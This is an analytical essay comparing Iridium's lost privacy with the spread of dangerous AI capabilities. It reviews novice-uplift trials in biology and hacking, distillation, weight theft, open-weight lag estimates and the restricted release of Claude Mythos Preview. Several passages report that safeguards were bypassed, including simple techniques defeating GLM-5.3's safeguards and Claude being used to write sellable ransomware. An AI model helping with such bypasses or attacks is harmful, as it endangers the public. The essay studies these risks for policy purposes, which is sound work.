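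The two sociologists gave some of their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several of its scientists had worked on the original, it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

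The Soviet case is weaker than it looks, because the four years reflect the need to build a plutonium industry as well as missing skill. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that designing a bomb was easier than the Soviet case implies, at least on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge is probably a bigger obstacle for a government that wants a reliable arsenal than for someone who would settle for one weapon that might work.

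### Who knows how to build a frontier model?

Much of what it takes to train a language model is public. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and free training code such as Karpathy's nanochat lets anyone practise on a small scale. DeepSeek has been unusually open for a company close to the frontier. Its December 2024 report on V3 describes the model's design, the use of less precise arithmetic to save computing, and the way the company divided the work among about 2,000 chips. Two months later DeepSeek also released some of the software it uses to run those chips efficiently.

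Reasoning models show how quickly a private method can become public. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but gave few details. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, along with a paper describing a fairly simple method. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarded the right answers, and repeated this many times. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which saved other teams from trying them. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing.

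OpenAI's secret lasted about four months. Other developers could then work from DeepSeek's paper, much as later eavesdroppers could work from the Munich hobbyists' code.

Researchers who change employers take with them some of the knowledge that published papers leave out. They can't lawfully take files, but they still have a sense of which ideas worked and which wasted six months. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in spring 2023 and released a competitive small model that September. California, where many of the leading firms are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

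Other knowledge is harder to get. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or full training code, so the AI company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them. Collecting good data is expensive, and a finished model doesn't show which documents its developer kept or threw away.

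Skill in large-scale engineering is the closest thing in AI to the bomb designers' tacit knowledge. Meta reported in 2024 that the training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers learn to keep such a run going mainly by doing it. Few organisations own enough chips to give them the chance, so the shortage of computing power also keeps this expertise scarce.

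But so far, private know-how has given the leading companies a lead of months rather than years, judging by how closely the best open-weight models follow theirs. Distillation has probably helped shorten that lag. A team that only wants to match a dangerous capability from two years ago doesn't need the latest secrets, because much of the relevant method has since been published.

AI itself now does a good deal of this work. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes that figure from the company's securities filing, which also put the code contributed per engineer each day at more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The amount of code is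 a poor measure of expertise, and the research estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even so, the increase since February is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the ratings.

AI models that can do engineering work could spread expertise or concentrate it. A small team can pay for engineering help that it would once have had to recruit, and knowledge stored in a model's weights is much easier to copy than a retired designer's judgement. If experienced people trained a model to manage large training runs and somebody released the weights, anyone with the hardware could use that skill.

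However, the companies keep their best researchers and AI models to themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If those models make the next discoveries, the methods may never be published, and fewer employees may understand them well enough to take them to a competitor. AI research assistants will therefore probably help the leaders stay ahead while their internal models are much better than the public ones. They are much less likely to keep any particular capability scarce, because the teams catching up also get better assistants every few months.

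### Why bioweapons programmes disappointed their sponsors

Someone who wants to misuse a finished model faces a different shortage of skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, has argued for years that this shortage is the main reason so few bioweapons programmes have succeeded. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she concluded from past American and Soviet programmes that gathering the right information and experts isn't enough for a programme to succeed. Her later book of the same name draws on interviews with scientists who worked in those programmes.

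*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes one of her examples, the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce it until a team from the institute came to work beside them. The staff then needed three more years to adapt the process to their plant. The whole effort took five years, even in a state programme with trained staff and the original designers' help.

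Her explanation is largely about organisation. A team that works together for years develops knowledge that no single member has, and loses it when it breaks up. Secret programmes find it especially hard to build this shared knowledge, because their precautions against detection also stop people from learning from each other. When inspectors or police approach, a group may halt its work, move equipment or destroy its records. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, so a lack of skill in one field won't necessarily stop a group that can switch to another.

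Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI changes little, because a model's advice is only another set of written instructions. A novice can't tell which parts are wrong, and even correct advice doesn't provide hands-on skill or the judgement to adapt the advice to a different laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks alone, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. Basic skills are also common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone. The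 team believes that the simplest forms of misuse require only these skills.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) also argues that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemical work to make an explosive. They also found that three models from 2024 could give accurate guidance on a virology procedure. But one man's success in chemistry doesn't show how many people would fail in biology, and they tested the guidance only in conversation, not by having a novice follow it in a laboratory.

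Each side is partly right about different projects. The Soviet factory had to produce a weapon in quantity, which is harder than a laboratory exercise, so a person with more modest aims might still succeed. But the figure of 131,500 degrees a year doesn't show that an untrained person could do the work alone. Researchers can test whether a model can make up for missing training.

### Novices with language models

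Models help beginners a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions and computer tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those who could use models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although they had far longer than the 15 to 30 minutes per question given to experts. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

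The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Novices sometimes failed to ask for the help they needed or didn't recognise a good answer. Most novices (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The results were very different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. They attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and received no scientific instruction from the staff.

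Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. Seventy-six had the internet with all known AI tools blocked, and 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' usual safety filters were off, so refusals should have hindered participants less than they would an ordinary user. Both groups had already taken a four-hour course in using language models.

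The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, they require skills similar to those needed to reconstruct a virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Five people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6%), compared with four of those who also had models (5.2%). The result surprised most of the people whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict it. Their paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

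| Success in all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard it was to be a beginner.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter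 less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to hold an instrument. But 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph, so the AI could not check their work visually.

Lack of manual skill also explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then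 used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and a method that could have worked.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Most people still failed, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable than the rest. But a computer can solve the problem of choosing the pieces, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. Newer models should remove some of the obstacles that stopped people in 2025, but people would still need practice to overcome the others.

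The trial's models are now old. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only on 7 August, two weeks before the end. By December 2026 the same companies were selling GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. After the forecasters saw the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with access to models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They had greatly overestimated the success rate the first time and may have overcorrected.

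The trial is slow to repeat. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year and expects good staff to be harder to find than money.

Tests of written plans are quicker but reveal less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 527 non-experts, done for Amazon to test one of its own models before release. Experts compared plans made with and without the model and found no material improvement in biology. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection doesn't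 regard the result as statistically significant. Nobody tried out the plans in either study, so the results can't establish how much hands-on skill matters. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but they are at an early stage.

Even a perfect repeat of the 2025 trial would leave out important cases. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and gave people separate, simplified tasks instead of one project to run from start to finish. A real attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials and run the whole project in secret. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, recruit a partner or already have a biology degree. The trial measured how models affect typical beginners. A trained biologist who lacks one particular skill may gain much more from a model, since they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Five beginners also completed the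 core tasks without AI. A society that relies on lack of skill for protection has to worry about the most able and persistent people, and the average result is weak evidence of what they could do.

### Novices and cyberattacks

A model can often carry out a step of a cyberattack instead of explaining it, as one did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, so the user may not need to learn anything. The more useful question is how much of an attack a beginner can hand over to the model.

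There is little good evidence on how AI affects beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one computer science student who was new to security competitions and surveyed 29 people who had tried one. The student already had about six years' experience running computer systems, and one person's progress is not enough to generalize from.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) had a much stronger design, though its participants weren't all beginners. It examined penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people mainly by experience, then randomly chose one from each pair to work with an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a light, inexpensive model. They also let the agent attack the same systems alone, with the same testing budget, and it didn't get into any machine on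 the internal network. Human skill evidently still mattered for that kind of intrusion, though an agent running a stronger model might have got further.

Breaking into a network takes a long series of steps that are hard to predict. Writing an attack for a flaw that a software company has just repaired is a narrower task, because the repair shows where the flaw is. AI therefore seems to have replaced skill sooner in narrow technical work than in whole operations.

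Criminals can sell one part of an operation instead of running all of it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that somebody in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and was offering it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that the seller couldn't have written the difficult parts, including the encryption, without Claude. This is one company's reading of one customer's activity, but it is a clear example of AI doing work that the user didn't know how to do. Anthropic closed the account, which it could do only because Claude ran on computers it controlled.

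## Can closed models and restricted access keep a capability scarce?

Iridium never had the kind of control that let Anthropic block the ransomware seller. An AI developer can restrict access to its own models as much as it likes, but it can't restrict access to anyone else's.

### How developers restrict a model

The basic restriction is to keep the weights on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who releases the weights loses these options permanently. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training.

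Monitoring works best against customers who misuse a model repeatedly or carelessly. Claude Mythos Preview is a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to *Section 3*, a summary of part of its technical documentation, Anthropic monitors it with small programs that read its internal activity for signs of misuse. But closing an account doesn't take back the answers the customer has already received, and a banned customer can return under another name. Also, in cybersecurity, an honest request to find a flaw can look exactly like a criminal's.

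For this reason, developers also vet customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Vetting keeps out strangers, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee of an approved firm. It also keeps out many people with good reasons to use these models, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software.

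Vetting is much weaker if approved users receive a copy of the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that customer.

The strictest option is to keep a model inside the company. OpenAI did this for a few months with the full version of GPT-2, and Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do it with future frontier models. Outsiders then can't misuse the model or train on its answers. But the company's own staff and software still use it, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company also gives up the revenue from selling the model, which is hard to do for long when a competitor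 is selling something similar.

### Ways around the restrictions

**Independent development** defeats all of these measures, because a developer can't stop others from building a similar model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentioned reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and AISI counted both models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The reports had badly underestimated OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could have corrected them.

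Distillation, or training on another model's answers, requires only an account. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models. The companies made these attributions themselves, and Anthropic used its figures to argue for stricter chip controls.

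Sixteen million exchanges is a large number for a company to miss, but it is a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation therefore can't replace ordinary training. It can train a model that already has broad knowledge to work through problems as a better model does, but we can't tell from the published figures how much the three companies gained from this.

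Distillation is also hard to prove from outside. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. Graphistry did not name Mythos Preview as a suspected source. If the suspicion is right, distillers can still learn much from the next best model when access to the best one is restricted.

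**Theft of the weights** gets around every restriction, including a decision never to release the model. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, has 320 billion parameters, or individual weights, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive at one byte each. In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 distinct ways someone might steal a model and concluded that protecting one against the most capable governments would take years of work.

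Stealing a model doesn't necessarily make its capability common. A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, both to hide the theft and to deny the model to its own rivals. Two parties would then have the capability instead of one. A leak like LLaMA's makes the capability available to everyone, and so does a competitor that publishes its weights, as several Chinese companies regularly do.

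### How far behind are open-weight models?

To estimate the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score, find when a closed model first scored as well, and count the time between the two results. The estimate depends on the tests used, which open-weight model is newest, and the date when the counting stops.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models using a version of Epoch AI's capability index that combines only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). It therefore roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months before the estimate appeared in mid-October. Epoch warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

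Z.ai had released the weights at the end of August, so part of this lag is the time since then. The same scores give a lag of about four to six months if the count stops on the day the weights came out. This shorter figure better measures how long the capability stayed closed, while the longer one is more useful for comparing what is available to each side on a given day.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

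The two headline figures therefore differ partly because Raschka was measuring general ability and partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro did not exist when Lee and Barry made their estimate. Open-weight developers do not always find hacking harder to copy than other skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, lagged less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI judged it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking and to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, overall.

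| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months by mid-October |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months at release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months at release |
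| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag in hacking ability of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. In general ability, Raschka's lags at release vary without much of a pattern: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Epoch AI's average for general ability was around three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that it was about four months in the first part of 2026.

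Benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Epoch AI also tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office, such as data analysis and graphic design. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

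AISI's long simulated attacks are closer to real hacking than most tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. No defenders were trying to stop it, so a real network might have been harder. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and an attacker with the weights can spend months adapting them.

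An open-weight model also tends to be cheaper by the time it catches up. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

All these comparisons start from the date a closed model was announced or released, but its developer had it earlier. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models, and according to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far stronger than anything they sell. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the company was ahead for six months. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best internal models than the published figures show, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

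### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of restricted access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release it generally. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the accompanying programme, Project Glasswing, a "differential access program", meaning that defenders get a capability before others do. Its dozens of participants included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

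Earlier models could find flaws in software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a usable attack technique, then combine several techniques into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic's engineers could give the model a task in the evening and find a working attack the next morning.

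Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but outside tests largely supported the claim. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, compared results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in developing attacks. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test the model, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed all 32 steps of the simulation "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

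Anthropic relaxed the restriction after about two months, when it launched two models of the same class in June. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* says that Mythos 5 was for approved security organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and government partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had similar underlying ability but stronger safeguards. From then on, Anthropic relied mainly on filters to keep the public from using the model for hacking, and vetted only customers who needed the filters relaxed.

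Outsiders were catching up at the same time, though how fast depends on the test:

| Model and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April (closed) | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 162, against 165 for Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.2, June (open-weight) | Finding one type of website flaw | Roughly the same range as Mythos |
| GLM-5.3, August (open-weight) | CyberGym | 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 |
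| GLM-5.3, August (open-weight) | ExploitBench | 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.3, August (open-weight) | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview |

The widely reported June result is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 had caught up. SecureWorld's *Alert* explains that the comparison covered a single kind of mistake, in which a website lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored only about 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. CAISI concluded that the model was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

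GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, is a more serious case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The scores in Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* are consistent with Mythos 5 keeping a clear lead in building attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. ExploitBench tests that skill, while CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws.

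Anthropic nevertheless treated GLM-5.3 as the end of the restricted period. Writing for the company on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution, but safeguards also barely hindered AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models.

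Later tests suggest that GLM-5.3 could do much of what Mythos Preview could, but less reliably. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models. In the Firefox experiment, reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), the attack needed only one visit to a web page to work. An attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds every time, because one success may be enough and little is lost when an attempt fails.

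Z.ai argued that its release helped defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, the company believes small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, rather than leaving them to a few closed-model companies. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, whose best-known members already had large security departments. An open release gives access to volunteers who would never pass a vetting process, but also to criminals on the same day.

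### What the US government added

A government can restrict a model even when its developer wants to sell it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, apparently Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were only days old. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

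An executive order that month had described a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licence requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government had created one in practice. A company has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary request if it knows the Commerce Department can remove its product from sale within days.

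The 19-day withdrawal did little to keep hacking ability scarce. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the withdrawal. People around the world were soon downloading the Chinese model, and the Commerce Department had no power to recall it. Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders were losing access to the best American model just as attackers gained a nearly comparable one that nobody could monitor. "Nearly comparable" overstates GLM-5.2's ability, since it stalled early in AISI's simulation, but Saxe was right that the order restricted only the model that its developer could already monitor.

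Other parts of government were already planning for the capability to spread. In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

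Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it. A ban might have kept American companies from hosting or using Chinese models, but it could hardly have stopped a foreign criminal from running a downloaded copy.

### How much time restriction bought

If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April, everyone with enough hardware could have used it that day. Instead, people outside Glasswing had to wait nearly five months, until the end of August, for an open-weight model that Anthropic considered similar. By Epoch AI's index, there was still no similar open-weight model in mid-October, more than six months after the announcement.

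Keeping the weights closed accounts for most of this time. Vetting added less, because the realistic alternative was to sell access to the public with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 about nine weeks later. Even nine weeks overstates the benefit, since GPT-5.5 was only slightly behind on Epoch's index. Vetting may also have slowed imitators by keeping them from training on Mythos Preview's answers, but nobody can measure that.

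Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 was four to six months behind on Epoch's index, just short of the low end of his estimate.

The months would matter little if the capability was never very dangerous. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A rush of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine"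 was the right word.

His evidence also comes from a period when the restriction had already had some effect. By the time criminals could download GLM-5.3, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. September was quiet, but defenders had by then spent nearly five months using a better tool than the attackers' new one, so it was an easier test than April would have been.

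The delay may be just as short in biology, where there is no equivalent of repairing 10,000 flaws. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the biological tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. Developers of closed models can still refuse such requests, but a user they refuse can download another model.

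## Where does the comparison between Iridium and AI fail?

A difference between Iridium and AI matters here only if it involves a feature that led to Iridium's loss of privacy. We therefore need to identify those features and check whether AI shares them. Other differences, such as Iridium's reliance on satellites, give us no reason to trust in scarce computing power.

### What an argument from analogy needs

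The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in known ways and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is Iridium, the target is AI, and the further feature is that difficulty stopped providing protection.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge arguments from analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as". Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that's no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

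A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But cold makes life harder, so the case for life is better on ancient Mars. Likewise, a difference between Iridium and AI may strengthen the argument.

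Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science writing in the 1960s, held that an argument by analogy needs a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. She also required that no known difference remove an essential part of that link. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but she considered that analogy unacceptable once they found that heat isn't conserved.

Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) sets a slightly more flexible requirement for analogies. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. The connection doesn't have to be a known cause. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and correctly guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too.

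People who compare AI with older technologies often leave the connection vague. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) gives the example of calling AI a new printing press. This could be a claim about the scale of distribution, the loss of authority by established experts or the speed of cultural change, and each would suggest different rules. The paper also separates the inevitable effects of a technology from those that depend on people's choices. Printing inevitably produced thousands of identical copies, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because of translators and sympathetic princes.

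The same distinction applies to Iridium. Any satellite that serves a small phone has to send a signal that people near the phone can also receive. Whether they can read it depends on whether Iridium's designers chose to encrypt it.

### The Iridium argument, premise by premise

The argument for treating Iridium as a warning about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Iridium didn't encrypt ordinary traffic, so only the difficulty of interception kept it private.
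2. Interception was difficult because equipment and knowledge were scarce.
3. The equipment became cheap because of demand unrelated to Iridium, and the knowledge became common because a few people worked out the signal format and published their code.
4. Few people have the most dangerous AI capabilities today, because compute, expertise or access is scarce.
5. Cheaper equipment and published solutions can end this scarcity too.
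6. Therefore, the most dangerous AI capabilities will not stay scarce.

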